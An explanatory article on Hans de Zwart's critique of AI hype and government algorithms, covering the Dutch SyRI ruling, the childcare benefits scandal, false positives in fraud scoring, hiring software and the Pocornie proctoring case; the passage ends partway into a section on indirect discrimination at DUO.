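# Hans de Zwart's critique of AI hype and algorithmic decision-making in government

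## De Zwart's work and the two Dutch cases behind the debate

Hans de Zwart is a Dutch philosopher of technology who writes and lectures about how computers affect civil rights. He thinks that people claim too much for artificial intelligence (AI), that software for sorting people tends to treat them unequally, and that citizens are less free when their government acts on predictions about them. Dutch public bodies have searched linked records for signs of benefit fraud since the 2000s. Two cases dominate the debate about this practice: SyRI, a data-linking system that a court stopped in 2020, and the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for repayment.

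De Zwart started as a physical education teacher in Amsterdam, became a consultant on the learning platform Moodle and then advised Shell on learning technology, according to Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *H. de Zwart (Hans)*. On 1 October 2013 he became director of Bits of Freedom, a Dutch organisation that campaigns for privacy and free communication online, as its board announced in *Hans de Zwart New Director, starting October 1st 2013* (2013). Evelyn Austin succeeded him on 23 September 2019, and he was due to stay until 1 January 2020 for the handover, according to Bits of Freedom's *Evelyn Austin our new Director from 23 September 2019* (2019).

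He now teaches and does research at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences. He co-founded the Racism and Technology Center, sits on its board, and writes there about technology that works worse for people with darker skin. At Radboud University he has been writing a PhD thesis titled *A Neorepublican Perspective on Automated Decision-making*. Neorepublicanism, a political theory associated with Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner, defines freedom as the absence of domination. The thesis appears to be unfinished. His profiles on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, and The Next Speaker, a speakers' bureau, both describe it as work in progress, but neither is dated.

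### Risk scores, false positives and proxies

One of de Zwart's talks is titled "The Future is False Positive". The term "false positive" is used in risk scoring. A risk score ranks a person or an application by the estimated chance of fraud or error. An agency that cannot check everybody checks the people with the highest scores. Some of them will have done nothing wrong, and they are the false positives.

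Even a fairly accurate system can wrongly flag many people. Suppose that 200 out of 10,000 benefit recipients commit fraud, and that a system catches 160 of them but also flags 5 per cent of the 9,800 honest recipients, which is 490 people. About three quarters of the 650 people flagged are then honest. The same effect appears wherever fraud is rare. How much it matters depends on what officials do next. A phone call to clear up a misunderstanding is a nuisance, but stopping a benefit can leave someone unable to pay the rent.

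A proxy is a seemingly neutral feature, such as a postcode, that stands in for a protected one, such as ethnicity. Officials using a database with no field for ethnicity may still flag one ethnic group more often than others, because members of that group tend to live in certain districts.

### How SyRI worked

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or System Risk Indication) was a Dutch government system that linked personal data from many agencies to flag people for fraud investigation. The Hague District Court's judgment that ended it, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), contains the most detailed official description of the system.

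The method was in use before a law specifically authorised it. In a 2005 project named Waterproof, officials compared water companies' consumption figures with the living situation of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. After the privacy regulator criticised the project, investigators moved the work into a closed environment that they named the "black box". Parliament supplied a specific legal basis as of 1 January 2014 by amending the SUWI Act, which governs the agencies for work and income, and a decree of September 2014 filled in the details. The regulator and the Council of State, which advises on Dutch legislation, had both objected that the plan was disproportionate. Wieringa recounts in *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability* that both chambers of parliament nevertheless passed the legislation without debate.

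The decree listed seventeen categories of data, including data on work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits, permits, civic integration duties and whether a person had health insurance. Officials could not add to the list at will, but the judges found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that fell outside it.

A SyRI project began when two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, asked the Minister of Social Affairs to run the system for a stated purpose. They had to specify the files they would supply and the risk model they wanted. The Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities, then replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes, joined the files and ran the coded records against the model. Each indicator that applied to a person earned points. If the total exceeded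 a fixed cut-off, the foundation decoded the person's identity and passed the data to analysts at the Social Affairs and Employment Inspectorate, who judged whether the case deserved investigation. If they decided it did, the minister sent a risk report to the bodies that had asked for the project. Police and prosecutors could also request the report.

The minister could keep that report in a register for up to two years, and nobody had to tell the person concerned. The law required only a notice in the Government Gazette when a project started and access to the register for anyone who asked.

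The government's examples of indicators were a bank balance that had risen sharply within a year, and a person who had several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and had registered multiple vehicles within a short time. The number of points depended partly on how rare the circumstance was, with rarer circumstances scoring higher. But an unusual circumstance is a sign of fraud only if something connects it to fraud. The State maintained that the inspectorate had verified its indicators in practice, but it showed the court no evidence of this.

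The parties disputed whether SyRI was a rule-based system, which applies criteria people have written in advance, or had derived its criteria from past cases. The State described a "simple decision tree" that compared existing facts and looked for discrepancies, and denied that the system learned or predicted anything. The claimants spoke of deep learning and data mining. The court could not verify the State's account because the State had disclosed neither the risk model nor the indicators. It accepted as a factual assumption that officials were not using deep learning or data mining at the time, but added that the legislation allowed both.

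The model was therefore more likely rule-based, which is consistent with a points scheme with a fixed threshold. However, the State's two descriptions don't fit together easily, since a decision tree sends a case down a series of branches while a points scheme adds up a total. The agencies also had to report what each flag led to, so that the inspectorate could adjust the model. People could therefore revise the criteria based on past cases even if the software did not.

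The results were poor. Wieringa counts five projects in four municipalities from 2015. In Eindhoven, the team had to work around the system for half of the investigation, partly because of bad data, and did not use it at all for the other half. In Capelle aan den IJssel, officials learned nothing from the system that they had not already learned by other means, and they pursued none of its leads. The Haarlem project ran out of time. Rotterdam cancelled one project after a month for lack of capacity and another in July 2019 after residents protested.

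### The judgment of 5 February 2020

At the end of 2016 a coalition of civil society groups filed a freedom of information request about SyRI. It received only part of the information it requested, and in March 2018 it sued the State. The claimants were the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, the Civil Rights Protection Platform, Privacy First, an association of psychotherapists, the national council of benefit clients and two writers. The trade union federation FNV joined them, and the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights sent the court a brief supporting many of their points. The court declared the claims of the client council and the two writers inadmissible, but this did not change the outcome.

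The court decided the case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and allows the state to interfere with it only where this is "necessary in a democratic society". That test includes a fair balance between the public interest and the intrusion. The judges sided with the State on the public interest. They accepted its figures of €153 million in social security fraud and €500 million to €1 billion in welfare fraud, agreed that there was a pressing need to act, and held that government should use new technology to fight fraud. They also rejected the argument that SyRI's failures counted against it, holding that the State did not have to prove beforehand that the instrument was effective.

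The legislation failed the balancing test. The court held that it was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The law contained no information about which facts could justify the conclusion that someone posed a higher risk, how the model worked, or how the inspectorate had validated it. People with a risk report could therefore hardly defend themselves, and people without one could not find out whether officials had handled their data properly. The court also objected to the quantity of data, because each agency judged the need for its own files and no independent body reviewed the whole combination beforehand. It declared Section 65 of the SUWI Act and the matching chapter of the decree non-binding, but left Section 64, the general basis for exchanging data, in force.

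The court left open the possibility that other legal safeguards could make up for secrecy, and did not rule that governments must publish their risk models. It dismissed the claim for disclosure of the Eindhoven and Capelle models, pointing to a separate administrative procedure. The State had withheld the model, the indicators and the data used in particular projects, arguing that citizens who knew them could adjust their behaviour. In their commentary *SyRI-wetgeving in strijd met artikel 8 EVRM*, the lawyers Bastiaans, Barkhuysen and Jak (2020) point out that the State might have shown the material to the judges alone. They doubt that this would have saved the legislation, because the safeguards arguably had to be in the law itself.

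The court left open whether SyRI discriminated, although press accounts often say it found discrimination. The claimants had argued that the State used SyRI only in districts already known as problem areas, so officials would find more irregularities there and confirm the districts' bad name. The State conceded that it used SyRI only in such districts, but the court replied that this need not be unlawful in itself. The court did see a risk that SyRI would "inadvertently" make links based on bias, for instance against people with a lower socio-economic status or an immigration background. Because the model and the indicators were secret, it could not assess whether the safeguards neutralised that risk. It therefore treated the risk of discrimination as a reason to demand transparency.

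Privacy First, one of the winning parties, writes that SyRI had discriminatory and stigmatising effects, which is what the claimants argued, and that the government had to stop profiling citizens through large-scale data analysis. The ruling was narrower than this account, since the judges said that using risk profiles does not in itself violate Article 8.

They also did not decide whether SyRI breached specific provisions of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, including its ban on certain fully automated decisions. Nor did they decide whether it violated the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy. In April 2020 the government announced that it would not appeal, so the judgment is final. Bastiaans and colleagues note that the judgment offers no checklist for future systems, and that the government soon sent parliament a new bill with a legal basis for some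 arrangements resembling SyRI.

### The childcare benefits scandal

The damage in the second case is far better documented, and software explains less of it. Dutch parents who use registered childcare can claim a benefit that covers part of the bill. They receive it in advance, based on an estimate, and the authorities settle the difference afterwards. For years the tax authority's benefits department treated parents as fraudsters on slight or mistaken grounds and demanded all the money back. By a common estimate, this happened to about 35,000 parents.

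Demands often ran to tens of thousands of euros because childcare in the Netherlands is expensive and the department could reclaim several years of payments at once. Heikkilä, a journalist writing for Politico, described a student with three children under six who received a bill of more than €100,000 and at first thought it was a mistake. The ordeal lasted nine years. Other families had to sell their homes.

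The bills were so large because of how officials and judges read the law, not because of an algorithm. Parents had to pay a share of their childcare costs, and those who could not prove they had paid all of it lost the entire benefit. For example, a family with costs of €12,000 might get a benefit of €10,000 and have to pay the other €2,000. If it could document only €1,500 of that share, it owed the full €10,000, whereas a proportionate rule would have meant a modest correction. The Council of State upheld this reading of the law until October 2019.

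After news in 2013 that gangs had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to collect benefits, politicians from many parties demanded a tougher approach to fraud, and officials came to suspect parents on a large scale. They formed teams to investigate childminding agencies, and when they distrusted an agency, they sometimes stopped payments to all its customers before examining individual files. They also labelled parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, often on thin grounds, which excluded them from ordinary repayment plans.

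The benefits department used a risk classification model to help decide whom to check. The model had learned from past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, whereas SyRI, according to the State, did not learn from examples. The department's model gave new applications a risk score, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores by hand. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in July 2020 that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and related uses of nationality data.

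The model's importance in the affair is disputed. Krott (2023), in *Kritische theorie en de toeslagenaffaire*, places a discriminatory algorithm at the centre of the affair and notes that families with low incomes and a migration background suffered most. Amnesty International did much the same in an October 2021 report whose Dutch title means "xenophobic machines", and the junior finance minister wrote to parliament about it a month later (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021).

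This is a strong explanation of who came under scrutiny, but not of why families went bankrupt, because the model did not set the amounts they had to repay. If the department had chosen whom to check at random, the strict rule would still have ruined parents over a missing receipt, though different parents. Biased selection would still have been wrong under a proportionate rule, but most of those selected would have faced a correction they could afford. The strict rule also makes it harder to say what counts as a false positive. Many parents had made some small error, so a flag could be technically right even when its consequences were wildly out of proportion.

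A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's third cabinet resigned over the affair on 15 January 2021. By then the government had promised each wronged parent at least €30,000. Nearly 70,000 parents had applied when registration closed at the end of 2023, and the authorities have recognised more than half of them as victims. Settling losses above that minimum has been much slower and was still under way in 2025.

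### The tax authority's algorithms in 2026

Some citizens are still trying to learn what officials recorded about them. On 30 September 2026, the Council of State ordered the finance minister to make a new decision on a request from two people who wanted to know whether they were on the tax authority's "black lists" (Raad van State, *Minister van Financiën moet nieuw besluit nemen op AVG-verzoek*, 2026). The minister had not searched a sealed data vault.

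The tax authority still uses scoring. The jury that gave it a prize for privacy violations said in Bits of Freedom's *Expertprijs Big Brother Awards 2025* (2025) that it used about a hundred algorithms and that the regulator considered half of them possibly discriminatory. A prize jury is a partisan source, but the regulator's own verdict a year later was hardly milder. The regulator has kept the tax authority under special supervision since 2024. On 11 November 2026, the government sent parliament the regulator's interim assessment and called it sharp and clear in an accompanying letter, available in 1848.nl's *Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst* (2026).

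The tax authority failed on ten of twelve points, according to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026). It could not show meaningful human involvement in decisions based on algorithms, and it did too little to prevent discrimination in automated selection. A spokesperson expected full compliance to take several more years. As with SyRI, the finding concerns missing safeguards and does not establish how often the tax authority discriminates today.

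An agency that holds no data on ethnicity cannot easily tell whether another feature is acting as a proxy for it. Monterie (2026), in *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole*, reports that the regulator now allows the tax authority, in exceptional cases, to use sensitive personal data to test for discrimination.

Dienst Toeslagen, the benefits service, is also using an algorithm for childcare benefit again. In a policy paper written after the scandal, it promised to prevent a repetition of past mistakes. Since 2022 it has used a model to find parents who may face a large repayment, so that a personal adviser can help them report changes in time. More than 1,800 parents had accepted this help by June 2024. Although the model is meant to help parents rather than detect fraud, the Netherlands Court of Audit found serious flaws in May 2025, including that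 colleagues who look for abuse could read the advisers' notes. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reported on 5 December 2026 that the service was still using the model and had not entered it in a register where citizens could inspect how it works.

### What de Zwart has said about the two cases

Very little on record connects de Zwart to SyRI or the benefits scandal. His university's list of his publications contains no title about either, and Bits of Freedom was not among the organisations that sued the State. The closest connection is that SyRI won one of Bits of Freedom's satirical Big Brother Awards in late November 2019, about ten weeks before the judgment. Austin had been director for two months by then, and de Zwart was due to stay only for the handover. His published work discusses profiling, discrimination and state power in general terms,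 and it applies to either case only as far as those arguments fit the facts.

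## Inflated claims: what he disputes about AI

De Zwart's objections to AI hype appear in a newspaper article, a report on hiring software, a podcast and the abstract of a conference paper. Most concern people who buy or deploy a system without knowing whether it works. He has never published a general attack on AI hype, and the publication list kept by Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences has no title on the subject.

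The word "hype" covers at least three claims: that AI is capable in general, that it can predict what a particular person will do, and that it improves public services. People often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others, even though a model that writes excellent code may be useless for identifying fraudsters, and a fairly good fraud model may still make a welfare office worse. De Zwart accepts the first claim up to a point, doubts the second, and thinks the third depends on politics.

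### ChatGPT in the classroom

In *Leuk of niet, door de opkomst van AI zul je als docent*, an opinion piece for the newspaper de Volkskrant, de Zwart (2024) took it for granted that ChatGPT had already changed how students work. As a teacher, he had come to recognise its mediocre tone and its paragraphs in flawless Dutch that were nearly empty. He had mixed feelings about students using it and leaned towards disliking it, but he expected them to use it whether teachers liked it or not, so teachers would have to change their assignments and tests.

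De Zwart disputed the claim that software can catch students who use ChatGPT to write their essays. An ordinary plagiarism scanner compares an essay with existing texts, and a teacher can look up any match. ChatGPT produces new text, which leaves nothing to match, so the scanner vendors added a feature that estimates the chance that a machine wrote the essay. Nobody can check that estimate against a source. De Zwart cited OpenAI's own figure that its detector flagged almost 10 per cent of human writing, and concluded that a school can't know whether it is accusing an honest student.

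The argument is stronger than the figure, because OpenAI had withdrawn that detector in July 2023 for being so inaccurate. Its error rate is weak evidence about the products that schools were paying for. De Zwart can also misjudge whether a machine wrote a text, but he responds to a suspicion by rewriting the assignment, without accusing anyone. He suggested that schools could pay for the extra work by cancelling their licences with the American companies that sell the software. This is his most concrete remark about money and AI. According to The Next Speaker, the weekly De Groene Amsterdammer has also interviewed him on that subject.

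### What sellers of hiring software can prove

He had looked more closely at the second claim, about predicting individuals, two years earlier in *Als de machine kiest* (de Zwart and Wiggers, 2022), a study of AI in recruitment that the city of Amsterdam commissioned. His co-author, Pascal Wiggers, leads the university's research group on responsible IT. The study draws on more than twenty interviews with vendors, recruiters and employers, according to its accompanying infographic.

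More than 150 recruitment products were on the Dutch market. Some vendors had applicants play simple online games and derived a profile from their reaction speed and planning. Others inferred character from the wording of a CV or letter. A few products analysed tone of voice or tiny facial movements, though none of the people interviewed used those. De Zwart and Wiggers warned that their overview relied on vendors' claims, some of which were undoubtedly questionable. They advised employers to ask whether any psychological research connects the game to the job, and whether an independent body such as COTAN, the Dutch committee that reviews psychological tests, has assessed it.

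Even an honest vendor has trouble telling whether its hiring product works, because an employer can see how the people it hired are doing but never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. A product can therefore look successful while it turns away better candidates.

This objection is weaker for fraud. A benefits agency can investigate a random sample of people its model did not flag and count the fraud cases the model missed. That costs money and means checking people who are under no suspicion, but an agency that hasn't done it doesn't know how well its model works.

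De Zwart and Wiggers also acknowledged the technology's advantages. Software can consider far more applicants than a recruiter has time for, and it won't mark someone down for an ugly font. Because its criteria are fixed, an employer can measure its bias more easily than a recruiter's. The vendors all told the two researchers that their products only give advice. De Zwart and Wiggers pointed out that this is no longer true when the software rejects applicants automatically, since no person ever looks at them.

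### "Never the problem"

In "Surveillance en XR", a 2024 episode of the Dutch technology podcast *Met Nerds om Tafel*, de Zwart said that for him technology "is actually never the problem" and that the politics behind it is. He doesn't think technology is neutral, though, and one of his talks is titled "Why technology is never neutral". In the podcast he gave the example of LinkedIn, where users without a job used to enter "looking for new opportunities" as their job title, and the site then invited their contacts to congratulate them on two years of it. He said this happened because the people who built the feature could not imagine being unemployed.

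He applied the same reasoning to government. He said that nobody who scores welfare applicants for fraud risk should be surprised when people get hurt, even if nobody intended it. He added that Amsterdam had built a welfare risk algorithm basically because it employed clever data scientists who were looking for a problem to solve. He offered no evidence for this in the conversation, and a welfare office that can't check every application does have a problem, whether or not it employs data scientists. Still, he describes a recognisable kind of hype, in which officials start from the technique and assume that there must be a use for it.

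De Zwart's remedy is what he calls moral imagination. Before building anything, a varied group should ask how someone with bad intentions could use it, whom it excludes, and what the worst possible headline about it would be. He tolerates more error when the stakes are lower. When the artist Karen Palmer described a film that changes with the viewer's facial expression, he doubted that faces show emotions in the same way everywhere, but said it hardly matters in an artwork if the machine misidentifies an emotion.

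### Why an accurate model flags mostly innocent people

Because fraud is rare, most of the people flagged can be honest, as the earlier example of 10,000 benefit recipients showed. A vendor's accuracy figure can also mislead when fraud is rarer still. In an illustration not taken from de Zwart, 1 per cent of 100,000 benefit claimants commit fraud, and a model catches 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else.

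| | Fraud | No fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 4,950 | 5,750 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 94,050 | 94,250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 800 of the 5,750 people flagged are guilty, or about 14 per cent. A vendor could still advertise the model as 95 per cent accurate, because it classifies 94,850 of the 100,000 claimants correctly. That figure is worthless here because a model that never flagged anybody would be 99 per cent accurate.

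The model is still useful to the agency, even though a person it flags is probably innocent. If the agency picked 5,750 claimants at random, it would expect to find about 58 fraudsters. With the model, it finds 800, about fourteen times as many.

Adjusting the threshold doesn't remove the difficulty. *Remember the Recall* (Geer and Roytman, 2018) explains the trade-off between recall, the share of real cases that a system finds, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. Raising recall also raises the number of false positives. Suppose the agency raises the threshold for flagging, so that the model catches only half the fraudsters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest claimants. It now flags 500 guilty and 990 innocent people. Precision has risen, but about two in three flags are still wrong, and 500 fraudsters go unnoticed.

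### How well can anyone predict a person's life?

The example takes the model's error rates as given. Whether real systems can match them is an empirical question that matters for de Zwart's main target. In *AI Prediction as Domination in Public Institutions*, he criticises "predictive optimization", which means using machine learning to predict what individuals will do and making decisions about them on that basis. *Do Ai Systems have Politics?* gives the examples of schools that assess students on a predicted grade instead of an exam, employers that hire on predicted productivity, and police forces that act on forecasts of who will commit a crime. De Zwart mentions the "fundamental unpredictability of human behaviour" in passing, but he does so as part of an argument about legitimate government and presents no data.

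The best-known data come from the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. They gave 160 research teams thousands of variables about American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades, eviction and a parent losing a job. The best models explained about a fifth of the variation in two of the outcomes and roughly a twentieth in the other four. These models barely beat a simple regression with four variables.

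That was a modest dataset by present standards, and more data might have helped. Ian Lundberg and colleagues returned to the study in 2024 and interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. They concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to remain unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets. A Danish team led by Germans Savcisens had more success with life2vec, a model similar to those used for language, trained on the national records of millions of people. It predicted who would die within four years with about 78 per cent accuracy. But half of the people in that test had died, far more than the true share in middle age. In a group with the true death rate, a much larger share of the deaths it predicted would not happen.

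These studies count most against forecasts of the distant future, but much fraud detection isn't forecasting. If a parent has overstated this year's childcare hours, an official can check them against invoices now. Poor results in predicting a teenager's grades don't show that a model can't find wrong applications. To establish whether it can, the agency needs its own figures on how many of the model's flags were right.

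### The Court of Audit's test of nine algorithms

Dutch agencies have seldom published such figures. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) examined nine government algorithms in *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), and six failed. Critics of government AI can easily overstate that result.

The auditors checked whether each agency had controlled the risks. They looked at who was responsible, how staff handled personal data, whether anyone tested for bias, and who could change the software. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on even one important point. The algorithms for rent benefit, state pensions and coronavirus support for businesses failed mainly because the agencies could not show that only the right employees had access. The police, the migration directorate and the agency for identity data had several shortcomings each. The identity data agency had outsourced the software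 that checks passport photos under a contract with no clear agreements about it, and could no longer tell whether the software worked properly.

The three that passed were all simple. One matches traffic fines to addresses, one helps assess whether people are medically fit to drive, and one sends municipalities signals for checking welfare payments. The Inlichtingenbureau, the foundation that had combined the files for SyRI, runs the third.

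This test does not measure how well a system predicts. Seven of the nine algorithms were technically simple, such as decision trees and data exchanges, so the audit provides little evidence about the claims made for machine learning. The auditors had also picked algorithms they expected to be risky, and they warned against drawing conclusions about the government as a whole. Their most telling finding about performance was that, in the business support scheme, the agency had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received. Nobody therefore knew whether it was approving and rejecting the right ones.

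The court's broader 2024 survey, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, counted 433 AI systems at 70 government organisations. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and they did not know whether about a third of those in use performed as expected. This supports de Zwart's complaint better than the six failures do, since it shows agencies using AI without finding out whether it helps.

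### The case for using it anyway

The same auditors, at the Algemene Rekenkamer, argue that the Dutch government takes millions of decisions a month and could not do its work properly without algorithms. In the business support scheme, the software approved low-risk applications automatically, and the money arrived within five days. It never rejected anyone automatically, because an official reviewed every application that it marked as high-risk. The state lost money if the software wrongly approved an application, but wrongly marking one as high-risk only led to a delay.

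Switching a system off also has a drawback. When the benefits service stopped using its discriminatory risk model in July 2020, it needed more people to check applications. The auditors also argue that algorithms are in principle more transparent than officials, because someone has written the instructions down. That is convincing for a decision tree but much less so for the passport software. These arguments show that a model saves labour, which de Zwart and Wiggers had also granted, but not that it flags the right people.

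Wiggers has since defended a middle position. According to the announcement of his inaugural lecture, he argues that AI is powerful but fundamentally unreliable, and that this is a starting point for using it responsibly rather than a reason to reject it (Hogeschool van Amsterdam, 2025).

### Does talk of hype understate AI?

AI as such is more than empty hype. In 2026 AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics, and programmers now rely on them daily. Bert Hubert, a Dutch software developer who advises on technology policy, opened a debate for the arts sector that September (Hubert, 2026, *Kunsten '92 praatje*). His slides list programming, translation and finding software flaws among the things AI does, next to a warning that "impressive" does not mean good, ethical or useful.

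AI's success in mathematics carries over poorly to predicting fraud. Unlike a mathematical problem, a claimant's file may not contain everything needed to reach the right answer. A computer can check a proof, but officials have to investigate to learn whether a prediction of fraud was right. Better AI might well help them compare invoices or spot forged documents, but an agency would have to test that too.

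Some Dutch critics think the effort to deflate AI is misguided, because people who keep calling it overrated will not notice how much power it already has. MP Laurens Dassen, in *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, complains that politicians treat one of the most far-reaching technologies ever as just another promising innovation, while its development outpaces democratic control. Veen, in *AI is geen koffiezetapparaat*, argues that the Dutch debate treats AI as something still to come when it already pervades society. He cites an investigation that found AI-written text in more than half of parliamentary debates.

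The objection works against people who dismiss AI, but de Zwart doesn't dismiss it. He wants teachers to change their courses because students use it, and he expects fraud scoring to hurt people whether or not it works. The legal scholar Hildebrandt took a similar position on targeted advertising in her lecture *Why Micro Targeting Does Not Work and Nevertheless Disrupts the Public Sphere* (2019). She called the belief that it works "alchemy and astrology" and put the burden of proof on those who sell it, but held that it does damage anyway. A false positive in a fraud investigation is this kind of harm, because it results from the model's weakness.

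The objection does hold against de Zwart when the harm comes from AI that works very well. His examples are essay detectors, hiring games and risk scores, which do damage largely by being wrong. They offer little guidance on a model that finds security holes better than most experts, or on the fear that AI could end humanity, which HP/De Tijd's *Met een AI-brein kun je geen zin meer zelf afmaken* (2026) describes as growing louder.

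## Unequal treatment: how he describes the harm to equality

Software can work well for most people and still fail one group badly. De Zwart has written about this since at least 2016, mainly in connection with racism, and he looks for the cause in institutions more than in code. In Civic Tech Field Guide's *Racism and Technology Center* (2022), the center of that name, which he co-founded, says it uses technology "as a mirror" to make existing racist practices in Dutch society visible. On this view, an organisation that already treats people unequally will tend to build or buy software that does the same. But software also leaves written criteria and logs, which outsiders can use to show unequal treatment that was hard to prove when the reasons for decisions were only in officials' heads.

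### From Facebook to face detection

In 2016 de Zwart published an article in de Volkskrant whose title means "Facebook is made for ethnic profiling". That same year, the American newsroom ProPublica reported that advertisers on Facebook could exclude people by "ethnic affinity". The complaint still holds, at least for job adverts. In February 2025 NL Times reported that the Dutch human rights institute considered Facebook's job adverts discriminatory, though by gender rather than ethnicity.

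He next criticized proctoring software, which watches students through their webcams while they take exams at home. He wrote an opinion piece about it for Het Parool in 2021 with Naomi Appelman and Jill Toh. The headline was a call for the University of Amsterdam not to hide the racism of proctoring behind fine words, according to the publication list of Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences.

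Proctoring software often relies on face detection, which checks whether a picture contains a face. (Face recognition tries to establish whose face it is.) In the Racism and Technology Center's *Current state of research* (2023), de Zwart wrote that every test, whatever the system, finds that detectors miss darker faces more often than lighter ones. A month earlier, in the Center's *Representing skin tone, or Google's hubris versus the simplicity of Crayola* (2023), he had discussed Google's new scale for describing skin tones. Such a scale helps engineers measure whether a detector fails on dark skin, but it doesn't oblige them to fix the problem.

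Later research supports him on the direction of the bias and also shows that the choice of system matters a great deal. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition systems based on older methods show high levels of bias* describes a study in which detectors missed 0.28 per cent of the people with the lightest skin and 24.34 per cent of those with the darkest. The researchers blamed outdated methods that remain common in open-source software. If better methods exist, an institution has less excuse for continuing to use a poor detector.

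### The Pocornie case

Robin Pocornie was a master's student in bioinformatics at VU Amsterdam during the pandemic, when the university made students take exams under the proctoring program Proctorio. The program sometimes failed to find her face and removed her from the exam with messages such as "room too dark", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022). It worked once she pointed an extra light at herself. She suspected that the program had failed because of her dark skin and complained to the university. The university denied that this was the cause, and Proctorio cited an external investigation that had found nothing wrong with the software.

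Pocornie took the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, with advice from the Center. NL Times quoted De Zwart as saying that a system meant to prevent cheating had itself proved unfair.

In December 2022, the institute issued an interim finding in her favour. It said research had shown that such software works less well on darker skin, and that this could lead to discrimination. DutchNews' *Software algorithm may have discriminated student* (2022) reported that the university then had ten weeks to prove the software had not discriminated. This shift in the burden of proof matters because a student cannot inspect the program.

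In October 2023 the institute ruled that VU Amsterdam had proved it did not discriminate against Pocornie by using Proctorio. The university had analysed its login data and argued that she did not have significantly more trouble than others taking the same exam. The institute attributed her delays to other causes, such as a poor internet connection and her glasses. But it added that the software might still discriminate in other situations, according to Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'*.

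The institute did find discrimination in how VU Amsterdam had handled her complaint. Advalvas' *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint* reports that the university left the complaint unaddressed for seven months, and that the institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination. The university apologised. Its own account, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), is milder and says the complaint was handled without sufficient care.

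The case is therefore poor evidence against Proctorio and better evidence for de Zwart's view that the trouble lies with institutions. One student's login data can help show what happened to her, but not how often the program fails for dark-skinned students. Privacy-Web's *Proctorio herkent zwarte mensen vaker niet* reports, citing RTL Nieuws, that the program does fail to recognise Black people more often. The institute also accepted that a university under pressure could rely on what the vendor told it, a much lower standard than the independent check de Zwart and Wiggers recommended to employers.

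### How hiring software preserves the status quo

Amsterdam commissioned *Als de machine kiest* mainly to find out how AI affects diversity in the labour market. De Zwart and Wiggers found that vendors often calibrate a product on the client's most successful employees. If most of these employees are men under 40, software that considers sex and age will probably learn to favour men under 40.

Deleting the two fields solves only part of the problem, since an address or a school can be a proxy for ethnicity or class. One interviewee said that an employer would have to remove a lot from a CV to prevent this.

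Testing the results for bias is also harder than it looks. Suppose a product selects 100 applicants, half of them women and half of them under 40. It passes separate checks for sex and age. But if all the men are under 40 and all the women are older, the product has rejected every young woman who applied. De Zwart and Wiggers warn that a system can disadvantage very specific groups in this way, and that only close monitoring of its results will reveal this.

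De Zwart and Wiggers (2022) turned the study into a discussion tool, *AI in Recruitment Discussietool*, and advise employers to spend at least half a day working through it, preferably with the vendor in the room. Its twenty questions cover fairness, data, human control, bias and validation. Employers have to say what they consider a fair procedure, whose data shaped the model of a good employee, whether people with a disability or weak Dutch can use the product, and how often anyone tests it.

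One question is whether applicants can refuse the AI or keep a bad result to themselves. Pocornie asked for a similar choice at a panel in Amsterdam, where she pointed out she could not have taken her exam without the software (van den Beukel (2023), in *Panel discussion on racism in AI*). The last question is what would happen if every employer used the same product. An applicant could then be rejected everywhere because of a bad score, whereas someone disliked by one recruiter can apply elsewhere.

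The tool has no pass mark. De Zwart and Wiggers say it doesn't matter if a group can't answer some of the questions, as long as it thinks about them. This improves the conversation, but an employer can still buy the product afterwards.

### "Does it work the same way for everybody?"

The tool applies the moral imagination that de Zwart recommends to designers in general. On Met Nerds om Tafel, he listed this question alongside those about abuse, exclusion and bad headlines. He does not accept a lack of bad intent as an excuse. When he was a teacher and pupils said they hadn't misbehaved on purpose, he would answer that they hadn't purposely avoided it either. He also said that the exercise needs political will. Karen Palmer, the artist on the same episode, was more optimistic. She thought the people behind the Dutch welfare system would have called it off after half an hour of such questions.

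The fraud checks at the student finance agency DUO are a good test of that optimism, though De Zwart's university lists no publication by him about the agency.

### DUO and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, as when the benefits service used nationality to score parents. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. To justify such a rule, a government must show that the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. If the disadvantaged group is an ethnic one, the European Court of Human Rights requires "very weighty reasons".

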